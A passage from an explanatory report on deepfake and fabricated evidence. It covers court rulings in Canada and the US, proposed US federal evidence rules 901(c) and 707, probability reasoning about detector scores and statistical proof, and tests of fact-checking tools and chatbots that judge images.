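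Dismissal is harsh if the plaintiffs had a valid claim, since they lost the benefit of their genuine evidence along with the fakes. But if judges excluded only the fakes they noticed, litigants would risk very little by submitting them. According to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, Kolakowski considered dismissal proportionate to the harm and wanted it to deter others. This deterrence argument depends on the finding that the plaintiffs acted intentionally, and would not justify dismissing the claim of someone who unknowingly submitted a fake.

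A court can also exclude an exhibit without deciding whether it is authentic. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Canada* (2026), a survey of AI in criminal justice, describes *R. v. Analib-Goortani*, a 2014 Ontario case. The prosecution offered a photograph from a website that appeared to show a police officer about to hit a woman with a baton during a protest in Toronto. The photograph had lost most of its metadata, and nobody came forward as the photographer. Both sides called experts. The judge excluded the photograph because the prosecution had not shown that it was authentic, and did not need to find that anyone had faked it.

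### Real footage called fake: R. v. Medow

In *R. v. Medow* (2025 ONCJ 661), by contrast, the defendant suggested that police footage was altered or even a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him. Medow, who had no lawyer, was on trial in Ontario for offences that included impersonating a police officer and assaulting one during a traffic stop of another motorist. According to CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026), the officer's body camera and the camera in the police car had both recorded the whole encounter.

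Justice Brock Jones accepted that realistic deepfakes are widespread and cited *R. v. Cheng* (2025 ONCJ 252) for taking judicial notice of this, which means treating a fact as too well known to need proof. But Jones held that mere speculation about falsified digital evidence is not enough to exclude it or reduce its weight. Canadian law treats admissibility and weight as separate questions. Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson (2026) explain in *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* that the party offering a digital file must satisfy the court that the file is what it is supposed to be, and that this test is not demanding. If the court admits the file, it must still decide how reliable it is.

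The ruling makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. A defendant has a motive to call damaging footage fake whether or not it is, so the accusation alone has a ratio close to 1. The fact accepted in *Cheng* concerns the base rate of deepfakes, which may be common on social media without being common among police recordings. The only specific evidence of editing was a blur over a motorist's face, which did not suggest that anyone had altered how the footage showed Medow's actions.

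Jones found that the officers' testimony was enough to authenticate the videos. But Medow was accusing the police of conspiring against him, which weakens that testimony as support. The two cameras recorded the same events, but the police controlled both. Evidence from the motorist, or logs from the company that stored the footage, would have been more independent.

Jones recognised part of this difficulty, warning that most defendants without lawyers cannot afford an expert and that prosecutors may need stronger evidence of authenticity in other cases. The ruling therefore creates no general presumption that police footage is genuine.

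Another Canadian case suggests what could support a claim that a recording is AI-generated. In *R. v. MD* (2024), also described by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, an Alberta judge rejected a suggestion that the complainant in a sexual assault case had used AI to create a recording. The judge noted that the defence had not shown that she knew how to use such technology, knew anyone who did, or had a particular motive to fabricate the conversation. No forensic analysis suggested fabrication either. Technical skill is a much less useful consideration now that convincing tools require little of it, but motive and forensic findings can still help distinguish fabricated recordings from genuine ones.

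American judges have been less consistent. In the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Audrey Mitchell describes the trial of Guy Reffitt over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The judge let Reffitt's lawyer question an FBI agent about possible AI manipulation of a video, although the lawyer could offer no support for the theory. In *Huang v. Tesla*, by contrast, the court criticised Tesla for refusing to confirm that a video of Elon Musk was authentic. Tesla had argued that Musk's fame made him a likely target for deepfakes, but the court saw that any famous person could use the same argument to disown a genuine recording.

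### A fabrication without visible flaws

*Mendones* shows that a judge can recognise a crude fake, but it provides little evidence of how many fakes judges miss. Suppose litigants submit 100 fabricated videos, of which 20 are crude. If judges catch 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the others, they will catch 18 crude videos and eight better ones. About 69% of the fakes they catch will be crude, compared with 20% of those submitted. These figures are illustrative, but any collection of reported cases will overrepresent crude fakes for the same reason. Erica Yew, a judge in Santa Clara County, told NBC News that she thinks fake or modified evidence is much more common than public reports suggest.

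Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, similarly argues in Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* that the *Mendones* videos were crude enough for the judge to spot, but that many people would struggle with what newer tools can produce. A better video of Haas would have had natural expressions, matching lip movements and no loop.

Comparison with a genuine recording could make such a fake more convincing. Someone could have used exhibit 36 to copy Haas's face, accent and pauses, and the judge might then have taken the resemblance as evidence that the fake was genuine. The same problem arises with audio recordings. In *USA v. Khalilian*, the defence argued that a recording of threats could be a deepfake, and prosecutors proposed that a witness who knew the defendant's voice could identify it. The judge replied, "That's probably enough to get it in." Mitchell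 objects that a familiar voice is now easy to fake.

Kolakowski's questions under oath would have remained useful against a better fake, because the answers do not depend on its quality. A court can ask who made the recording, when and on what device, and it can demand the original file. It can also ask the supposed witness whether they made the statement. If Haas had denied making it, that would have been strong evidence of fraud even if the video had been flawless.

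But Kolakowski asked these questions because the videos looked wrong. If a video looked flawless, someone else would have to raise doubts about it. The defendants might know that Haas was somewhere else that day, or a court could require basic information about every recording, as some proposed evidence rules would in certain disputes. A detector could also prompt questions, but detectors often miss fakes from unfamiliar generators, so a low score would be weak grounds for skipping the questions.

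The court cannot question a witness who has died, and Maridol Mendones said some of hers had. It would then have to rely on the original file, the device and other people who knew about the recording. If the plaintiffs could produce none of these, the judge could exclude the video for lack of authentication, as in *Analib-Goortani*, without deciding whether AI had made it.

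## Proposed evidence rules and whether a score can meet a standard of proof

Suppose the parents of the child in the underpass photograph sue the city in a US federal court for failing to close the road. They offer the photograph as evidence of how deep the water was. The city's lawyer runs it through a detector, gets a score of 97% and objects that the photograph is a deepfake. Under the current rules, the jury would probably still see the photograph. Draft Rule 901(c) would sometimes make the parents prove more about the photograph, and draft Rule 707 would make it harder for the city to show the jury the score without an expert.

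### The current threshold

Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an exhibit to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the exhibit is what that party claims it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the exhibit is probably authentic. If so, the jury decides whether it is. The woman's testimony that she took the photograph would be enough, and testimony from a neighbour who recognises the underpass and the child might be enough too.

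The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, describes a 2026 Virginia case, *Burnley v. Valentin*, in the papers for its May meeting. The defendant denied being the speaker in a recorded phone call and called the recording a deepfake. After a hearing, the court accepted the recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice. The ruling has the same weakness as the judge's remark in *USA v. Khalilian*, since a familiar voice is easy to clone.

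### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, sets out its working draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Under the draft, the challenger must first present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the exhibit, in whole or in part. Merely claiming that the exhibit is a deepfake would not be enough. If the city offered only that claim, Rule 901(a) would apply as usual, and the woman's testimony would be enough to admit the photograph.

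If the city met the first step, the parents would have to persuade the judge that the photograph is more likely than not authentic. The judge would weigh the evidence and decide, rather than ask whether a jury could find the photograph authentic. According to the committee's explanatory note, a witness with knowledge of the scene would ordinarily no longer be enough, because that person might mistake a deepfake for a real photograph. This reasoning fits the neighbour better than the woman, who could lie about having taken the photograph but could hardly be mistaken about it. Her original file would also support her. If the judge admitted the photograph, the city could still argue to the jury that it was fake.

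The draft covers only generative AI. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, defended this limit by arguing that other fakes are easier to detect. The limit could produce odd results. For example, someone challenging the White House arrest photograph could prove it was altered by producing the earlier version, but might be unable to prove that anyone had used generative AI. Furman asked whether the rule should cover every claim of fakery, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra replied that this would disturb settled law, including the law on evidence from social media.

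### Could a score meet the first step?

"Sufficient to support a finding" means that a reasonable juror could find fabrication more likely than not, so the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds of fabrication must exceed 1. If the city's detector performs like FaceOnLive in the Dublin test, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 8.75, and the probability of fabrication exceeds 50% only if more than about 10% of comparable photographs are fake. If the score's likelihood ratio is 32, as it might be for a well-calibrated detector, about 3% would be enough.

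The answer therefore depends on which photographs are treated as comparable. A base rate of 10% seems too high for pictures whose photographers are willing to testify under oath, but it may be too low for clips from anonymous accounts. Since the judge asks only what a reasonable juror could find, the city could rely on the highest reasonable base rate. It would still have to justify that rate, and it cannot do so with a screenshot reading "97%".

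The committee's papers include an article from the legal newspaper The Legal Intelligencer that criticises results such as "86% likelihood that this video is a deepfake". A detector may give such a figure when no one has considered whether compression or later processing caused it. The parents could easily test that explanation by running the same detector on other photographs the woman had sent through the same messaging app.

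Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked the committee how a challenger could meet the first step if deepfakes become undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but suggested looking outside the image, for instance at which device the file came from and whether it sits among genuine files. He excerpts a Forbes article in which Lars Daniel, a digital forensic examiner, explains that a genuine photograph usually sits in a camera roll with thousands of others and has metadata that fits the phone's own records. But the proponent or a friendly witness often has the phone, so the city might have to ask the court for access before it could meet the first step.

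Furman worried instead that the step might be too easy, since a defendant could swear that he was not the person in the video. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient. A survey in the committee's papers suggests that many judges would not demand much. Of 679 federal judges who described what they would require from a challenger, 42% mentioned some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit or technical evidence of inauthenticity. Another 35% wanted an argument for suspecting a deepfake, and only 3% asked for expert evidence. Many of them might accept a detector score, especially with an affidavit, even where the arithmetic shows that the score is weak evidence.

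### Showing the score to the jury

Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and reflects reliable methods reliably applied to the case. If a forensic expert relied on the detector, the judge would examine its reliability as part of the expert's method. But the rule does not clearly apply if the city calls a paralegal who uploaded the photograph and can only read out the result.

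Draft Rule 707 addresses that gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to AI output offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to a human witness giving the same opinion. The version revised in May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

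Validation matters because even developers often can't explain why a detector gave a particular score. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) proposes addressing this problem by showing how the developers trained the system and proving a low error rate, for example through validation studies. The 2026 version adds that an expert should explain the training.

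The note to the draft also lists questions for the judge, and many commercial detectors would do badly on them:

| Question for the judge | Difficulty for a detector |
|---|---|
| Do the training data represent the population in the case? | Most developers disclose little about their training images |
| Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances? | Tests on portraits say little about compressed pictures of a flood |
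| Can someone reproduce or audit the result? | The company may have updated the detector since the test |
| Have independent evaluators had access to it? | The Dublin team tested free tools, on 60 real images |

Passing this test would not show how strongly the score supports the city's case. A judge could find a detector reliable even though it wrongly flags 8% of real photographs, so the city's expert should still give the jury the error rates and the likelihood ratio.

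The text of draft Rule 901(c) does not settle whether the challenger's evidence must itself be admissible. The rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not bind judges when they decide preliminary questions about admissibility. The city might therefore be able to use a score at the first step of Rule 901(c) even if draft Rule 707 would keep it from the jury.

### From publication to a possible shelving

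The committee began studying AI evidence in 2023. On 2 May 2025 it recommended publishing Rule 707 for public comment, according to that year's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025). It did not publish Rule 901(c). *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee saw less need for comments on deepfakes and wanted a provision it could bring forward quickly if problems arose.

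The judiciary published Rule 707 that August. Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance either draft. It narrowed Rule 707 from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence, partly to exclude material such as emails and faxes, and planned to consult technical experts and trial lawyers about both rules at a symposium in October. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, writes in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the committee wanted to learn from the symposium whether the rules were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

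OpenAI told the judiciary on 15 October that even future advances might not produce a scientific way to detect AI video, according to *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026) in 台灣大紀元, the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that Meta also warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts. These warnings support the view that jurors need protection, but they also weaken the case for relying on judges, because a judge without a reliable detector has no technical advantage over a jury.

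Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. It attributes the lack of progress to concerns about burdens on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. An article abstract posted on 25 November still described both rules as "under consideration". Furman had estimated that Rule 901(c) could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest if the judiciary published it in summer 2026. A year's delay would move that date to December 2029.

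### The case for acting and the case for waiting

Supporters of Rule 901(c) argue that courts are already reaching inconsistent results. In *Matter of M.S.*, decided in February 2026, New York's highest court held 4–3 that nobody had properly authenticated videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The furniture in the videos matched the home, but the majority observed that deepfakes often include real details and noted that someone who had held the videos had technical skill. The dissenters objected that the ruling made the proponent disprove an unsupported accusation, and one of them, Judge Singas, praised the federal draft as a better approach. Capra told the committee that the draft would have changed the result in both *M.S.* and *Burnley*.

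Other courts have handled deepfake claims without a new rule. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa appeals court dismissed a defendant's deepfake claim because nothing in the record supported it. Capra concedes that the first step of draft Rule 901(c) would work the same way. But the Iowa court did not have to decide what happens when the challenger does have evidence, which is where the draft would change the law most.

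Fabricated recordings have led to at least one wrongful indictment, in Texas, where an informant gave the federal government false audiovisual material. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without giving a reason. The truth came out in January 2026, when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice in *United States v. Hernandez*. The committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed the fabrication.

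Nobody has established that the informant used AI, so the Texas case is better evidence about fabrication in general than about deepfakes. It is also a weak argument for draft Rule 901(c), which would not apply if the informant had used an ordinary editing program. Nor could the rule have prevented the indictment, because the rules on authenticating exhibits do not bind grand juries.

The survey supports waiting, though less strongly than it first appears. Of the 931 federal judges who responded, 15 had faced a claim that an image, video or recording was a deepfake. This count leaves out fakes that nobody suspected and may include real recordings that someone wrongly challenged, so it doesn't show how often deepfakes are offered as evidence. Among judges who had never faced such a claim, 55% favoured amending the rules, compared with five of the 15 who had. The second group is too small to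 show that experience changes judges' minds.

Shapiro argued that courts have long dealt with edited photographs, and that a special rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to routinely hire experts. Another committee member pointed out that knowingly presenting fabricated evidence is already a crime. Furman thought deepfakes were different from older forgeries because they are easy to make, hard to detect, and hard for jurors to disregard when they show someone committing an act.

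The evidence is poor for Capra's prediction that judges will become better than jurors at this task because they will see more cases. Legal training gave no advantage in the Florida State experiment, and judges rarely learn whether a disputed recording was real, so experience may make them more confident but no more accurate. The stronger argument for letting judges decide is that they can order a party to produce the original file before the jury sees anything.

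The law professor Edward Cheng opposes new rules for a different reason. He argues that if fakes become common, jurors will trust recordings less and rely more on the witness who presents them, as they do with other kinds of evidence. Capra replies that jurors could be fooled for years before they adjust, and that general distrust would apply equally to real and fake videos. Cheng is right that the prevalence of fakes should influence a juror's starting point, but the juror would still need evidence about the particular video.

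The dispute over Rule 707 is also partly about whether the problem exists yet. A witness whose testimony appears in a January hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026) had found no case in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert. Nicole Owens, who heads the federal defenders' office in Idaho, told the committee that such evidence is already coming in through police witnesses who can't explain how the software works. Trial judges often rule on these objections without a written opinion, so a search of published cases would miss those rulings. WLF separately objects in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule's own wording would let in more unreliable evidence. The revised draft partly addresses this by normally requiring an expert for admission. But once the judge has admitted the output, the jury might still hear it without an expert for the other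 side to cross-examine, which is LCJ's main concern.

### A hybrid test and the Canadian approach

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose a compromise based on their finding that people, including judges, did no better than chance. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, the challenger would have to give a "specific, articulable basis" for believing that AI had generated or materially altered the exhibit. The proponent would then have to show that the exhibit was more likely than not authentic. Judges would routinely use technical screening, provenance inquiries and expert help, and no single tool could settle the matter.

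This first step seems easier to meet than Rule 901(c)'s, because a reason for suspicion need not be strong enough to support a finding. The city could offer its 97% score as a basis specific to this photograph. A court using the hybrid test should require challengers to disclose every detector they tried and every result, so that they can't report only the most helpful one. With that safeguard, a score could justify asking the woman for her original file, which would be little trouble for her if the photograph is real.

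The Canadian Judicial Council, whose members are senior judges, chose to explain existing law. In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, Lee (2026) writes that the council's guidance does not bind courts and covers the risks that someone may present fabricated material as genuine or dismiss genuine material as fake. Judges should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, without accepting it merely because the technology exists or dismissing it out of hand.

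On those principles, a detector would aid the judge, and its score would be one piece of evidence among others. A party relying on it would normally need an expert to explain the method and its error rates, since Canadian courts require a qualified witness for technical opinions. Ontario may soon go further. In *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, Wilbur (2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has been drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have a text in November.

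| Approach | What the challenger must offer | What the proponent must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a), current US law | No set requirement | Enough for a jury to find the exhibit authentic |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough to support a finding of fabrication by generative AI | Authenticity is more likely than not |
| Hybrid test | A specific basis for suspecting generation or material alteration by AI | Authenticity is more likely than not |
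| Canadian guidance | More than the fact that deepfakes exist | Enough to meet the existing low test for admission; the court then weighs reliability |

### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether a probability above 50% is enough on its own to meet the "more likely than not" standard. They use cases in which the probability is high enough but a verdict still seems wrong.

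In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets, and nobody saw who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the entrance fee. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, so he loses if any probability above 50% is enough. The organisers could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

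The other standard example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case. A bus forced Betty Smith's car off its course at night, and her evidence against Rapid Transit was essentially that it was the only company licensed to run buses on that street. The court accepted that the odds somewhat favoured her but held that this was not enough. In the version philosophers use, one company owns 80% of the town's blue buses and a blue bus hits a pedestrian. Most people would not hold the company liable on its market share alone. They would be more willing to hold it liable if a witness who is right 80% of the time said the bus belonged to the company, although the probability could be the same.

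In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) explains the difference by causation. If the witness is right, the company's bus caused the witness to see what they saw. The accident did not cause the company's 80% market share. That share would be the same whichever company's bus hit the pedestrian, so it does not connect this company to this accident.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, call a court's belief *sensitive* if the court would probably not have held it had the claim been false. The belief that the spectator didn't pay is not sensitive, because if he had paid, the count of seats and payments would have looked almost the same and the court would still have found against him. They think courts should care about sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for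 its own sake. If a spectator faces the same verdict whether he pays or not, the law gives him no incentive to pay.

Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018) uses the idea of *normic support*. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If a witness was wrong about which company owned a bus, there should be an explanation, such as poor light or a lie. But if the only evidence was that one company has the largest market share, no explanation is needed when the bus turns out to belong to a smaller company, since some buses do.

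### The probabilist reply

Probabilists, who think the standard of proof is a threshold of probability, have several answers, one of which is to count errors. If 100 pedestrians bring the blue bus case, finding against the company every time gives 80 correct verdicts and 20 wrong ones. Rejecting the statistics and dismissing every case gives 80 wrong verdicts, four times as many, although it spares the company from paying for accidents it did not cause.

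David Kaye (1979), in *The Paradox of the Gatecrasher and Other Stories*, argues that the probability in such cases is lower than it looks. A plaintiff who sues with only a statistic has probably failed to look for better evidence, or has found some and left it out. A reasonable juror should take that into account, which may bring the probability below one half. This explains many real cases, but Cohen can stipulate that no other evidence exists.

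In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer questions the distinction because judgments about individual evidence also depend on generalisations. People trust an eyewitness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right. Courts also accept DNA matches, whose strength depends on how common the profile is in a population. Thomson could reply that the DNA is at the scene because the culprit was there, so the match has the causal connection that market share lacks.

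### Whether a score resembles market share

A detector score is causally connected to the exhibit. The detector computed the 97% from the pixels of the underpass photograph, and a different photograph could have scored 3%. In this respect the score is more like the witness's report than the number of empty seats at a till. Interpreting the score requires a reference population of other images, but that does not make it merely statistical evidence, because the witness's 80% reliability also comes from other occasions.

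Thomson's account, however, requires that AI generation left the traces that raised the score. If compression by the messaging app raised it, the photograph caused the score but generation did not. The marketplace-review detector that had mostly learned to recognise file formats shows how easily this can happen.

The city's inference from the 97% score is sensitive if the detector would not have scored the underpass photograph that high had it been real. FaceOnLive flagged only 8% of real images in Dublin, so it probably would not give a typical real image such a high score, but this photograph may not be typical. That is a reason to run the parents' test on the woman's other photographs. If those photographs, which are known to be real, also get high scores, the city's inference is insensitive and the court should give the score little weight.

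Normic support gives a less clear result. When the real Netanyahu café video scored 96.9%, people suggested the blurred background as an explanation, so they did not treat the error as routine. But if a detector regularly flags 8% of ordinary real photographs for reasons nobody can identify, another false flag needs little explanation. An examiner's specific finding can provide stronger normic support. If the firefighter's strap connects to nothing, anyone who says the photograph is real must explain where the rest of the strap went.

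A base rate is much closer to Cohen's rodeo. If 60% of comparable pictures are fake, as in the Dublin test, a court that accepted that figure as proof could declare every picture in the group fake, including the 40% that are real. The same problem arises with a recalibrated detector that can't tell real images from fakes and gives each one a 60% chance of being fake.

Courts should therefore see the likelihood ratio and the base rate separately, as well as the posterior probability that combines them. Critics of bare statistics could then require that the evidence about the photograph itself support the claim, and probabilists could check that the base rate was suitable. The two groups would still disagree about a case in which the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the posterior probability came almost entirely from the base rate.

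### Why 59% may not be enough

In the earlier calculation from the Dublin data, an image had a 59% chance of being fake if the examiner called it fake, FaceOnLive called it real, and 25% of comparable images were fake. A probabilist who trusted that figure would say it met the civil standard. A court has several reasons to hesitate, and most of them apply even if probabilism is correct.

The result depends on the choice of 25%. With a likelihood ratio of 4.4, the probability that the image is fake exceeds one half only if more than about 18.5% of comparable images are fake. The best source an expert has for that rate is usually a study of some other collection of images.

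The Dublin examiner's ratio is also uncertain. Its range of about 6 to 50 means that, with everything else the same, the 59% could be anywhere from about 40% to 84%. A court can still act on its best estimate, but it should not treat an estimate only nine points above the threshold as a measurement that has cleared it.

The number also leaves out most of what the court could learn, including the photographer's testimony, the original file, other recordings and the motives of the people involved. This is Kaye's point about missing evidence. If the woman refuses to hand over her phone without a good reason, the probability of a fake should rise. If the city never asked for it, the court can infer more about the city's preparation than about the photograph.

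Whether 59% is enough depends on who has to prove what. If the city has to prove that the photograph is fake, it would argue that 59% is just enough. At the second step of Rule 901(c), the parents have to prove that the photograph is authentic. A 59% chance of a fake would leave them with at most 41%, because a photograph that no AI has touched can still show a different flood. To get comfortably above 50%, they would need further evidence that is about twice as likely if the photograph is authentic as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of two). The frames the woman took just before and after could provide much stronger evidence than that.

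## Fact-checking tools and how to publish a disputed finding

A fact-checker can't order the woman to hand over the frames she took before and after the underpass photograph, and readers want an answer the same day. Some readers ask a chatbot instead, and in February 2026 Full Fact began testing what chatbots tell them.

### Full Fact's trial of chatbots

Shortly before publishing a fact-check, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, then asked again after the article appeared. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

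In 14 of the 33 earlier cases, at least one chatbot accepted an AI-generated, fake or edited picture or video as genuine. In another ten, chatbots attached real material to the wrong event. Grok and ChatGPT, for instance, misidentified a fire near Glasgow Central station as one in Tel Aviv. A chatbot labeled real material AI-generated only once, when Gemini 3.1 Pro misjudged footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates.

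One of the fakes supposedly showed a cabin window from a Ryanair flight on which a passenger nearly went out through a window. Most of the models in the trial (Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro) classified the picture as real. The incident did happen, so news reports about it may have made the picture seem more credible. All three models gave the correct answer after Full Fact published its article.

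Other answers improved less. Four models had accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a photo from the Artemis II mission. Grok later used Full Fact's article to reach the right answer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro repeated their mistake. Grok also corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact's fact-checks had appeared, so it doesn't show what Gemini would have told a reader before then. OpenAI pointed out that prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A chatbot that couldn't open a link would have answered without seeing the image or video.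 The trial is therefore better evidence of how well chatbots advise people on news than of how well they judge an uploaded image.

### When a chatbot repeats a fact-check

A reader who looks up the Ryanair picture now might find Full Fact, Grok and Gemini all labelling it fake. If both chatbots' answers came from Full Fact, the reader has only one independent source.

Suppose a fact-checker calls 95% of fake pictures fake and wrongly does the same to 1% of real ones. Its verdict of "fake" then has a likelihood ratio of 95. A chatbot that copies the verdict will answer "fake" whether the fact-checker was right or wrong, so its answer multiplies the ratio by 1, leaving it at 95. A reader who treated the original verdict and two such copies as independent and equally reliable would calculate 95 × 95 × 95 and get more than 850,000.

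Of the chatbots' 39 errors, 33 occurred before Full Fact had published its article, so the chatbots could not have relied on it. Chatbots can also copy from bad sources. One Gemini model gave the false answer that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, with links to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

Readers can check whether a chatbot is repeating a fact-check by following the links it cites. If a link leads to the fact-check, they should count only the fact-check as evidence. A photographer's original or a second recording is new evidence, which readers should examine themselves because a chatbot can misreport what it finds, as Gemini did with watermarks.

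### ImageWhisperer

Henk van Ess, the trainer who wrote GIJN's detection guide, has built a tool that collects several kinds of evidence about a picture. In GIJN's *Reporter’s Guide to Detecting AI-Generated Content*, van Ess writes that it differs from most AI tools by telling users when it doesn't know. ImageWhisperer left its test phase in June 2026 and runs 44 checks on each picture:

| Group | Checks | What they examine |
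|---|---|---|
| Detection models | 12 | Traces of AI generation, or of a real camera |
| Editing detectors | 5 | Regions that someone may have changed |
| AI visual inspection | 8 | Anatomy, shadows, lettering and likely location |
| Forensic analyses | 8 | Metadata, compression, perspective and content credentials |
| External checks | 11 | Earlier copies, published fact-checks and the claimed place |

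Fixed rules turn the results into a colour. Red means strong evidence of AI generation, orange means mixed signals, and green means the models detected no evidence of it. Blue means a person needs to investigate, for instance because news sources conflict or the visual inspection raised a concern that the forensic checks did not confirm. That person will usually be the journalist who uploaded the picture.

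Most checks can't change the verdict unless another check supports them. Exceptions include a match in the tool's database of known fakes and a signed content credential that discloses AI generation.

Van Ess introduced the rule about support after a failure described in ImageWhisperer's *Why AI Detection Fails on the Fakes That Matter Most*. Three models gave scores of 69%, 94% and 99% to a fake picture of the Canadian politician Justin Trudeau at Davos. The tool relied on the lowest score and reported the result as inconclusive, although faces in the background had visibly melted. Under the new rule, the two high scores produce a verdict of "likely AI". In another case, the tool had passed a picture of a real man pasted in front of the Eiffel Tower, because it was checking for a fully generated image. It now compares the camera noise in the foreground and background.

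### How many of the checks are independent

Requiring two checks to agree helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. According to ImageWhisperer's description of its checks, several of its specialist detectors use measurements from the same vision model, DINOv2. The main detector, B-Free, is also built on DINOv2. If DINOv2 responds oddly to a compressed photograph, several detectors could be wrong together.

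The eight visual inspections come from a single request to one AI model, so they are closer to one opinion than to eight. The tool also gives that model its web search results, so if the search finds an article calling the picture fake, the model's description of "suspicious" shadows may reflect the article.

The written explanation is even less independent, because ImageWhisperer removes advice that contradicts the verdict. This prevents a confusing report but can also hide a useful objection. Since March, the tool has also left one specialist detector's score out of the evidence summary because that detector wrongly flags formal and ceremonial photographs, but the rules that determine the verdict still use the score.

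ImageWhisperer sends pictures to Hive and Sightengine, so a journalist who uses all three does not get three separate opinions. Its search for published fact-checks has the same problem as a chatbot that repeats Full Fact, because repeating a fact-check does not independently confirm it.

Checks are more independent when they use information from outside the picture, such as an earlier copy of it or a street view of the claimed location. Metadata is also separate from the pixels, but someone can falsify it.

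### Whether anyone has tested it

ImageWhisperer's *Detection Accuracy* (2026) gives a detection rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 5%, so a flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 19. Both rates come from an internal evaluation of more than 7,700 analyses of users' uploads. Measuring accuracy requires knowing where each picture came from, and people usually upload a picture because they don't know. ImageWhisperer's *Full Reference* also gives a lower figure of about 85.3%, from 2,279 analyses by an early version.

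ImageWhisperer's accuracy page compares the tool with an "industry average" of 71% detection and 18% false positives. One source it cites is *Improving Synthetically Generated Image Detection in Cross-Concept Settings* (Dogoulis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2023), which it describes as a study of 16 detectors and 2.6 million images. *Improving Synthetically Generated Image Detection* actually tested one detector design on a few thousand images at a time, from two generators. Elsewhere the page attributes the same 16 methods and 2.6 million images to a benchmark from February 2026, so the citation is probably a mix-up. Until van Ess corrects it, the comparison is poor evidence that ImageWhisperer outperforms other tools.

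In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, researchers from the University of Naples and Google DeepMind report that B-Free handles unfamiliar images better than earlier detectors and gives better-calibrated results. Their evaluation supports van Ess's choice of B-Free as a component but doesn't test the rules that combine it with the other checks.

Van Ess invites outsiders to test the whole tool and publish what they find. Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* (2023) offers a simple method to follow. Investigators gave a detector images of known origin, and the detector caught all 100 of the first Midjourney images but wrongly flagged some real ones. A test of ImageWhisperer should use new fakes that no fact-checker has published, because otherwise it would partly measure how many test images were already in the tool's database.

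### Two scores of 99% and one original photograph

Fact-checkers also have to decide how to present such results. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) is about a TikTok picture of Trump with John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999. The article, dated 1 December, first reports that two tools rated the picture at least 99% likely to contain AI-generated content, and then that the original photograph, which The New York Times published in June 2025, shows Trump alone.

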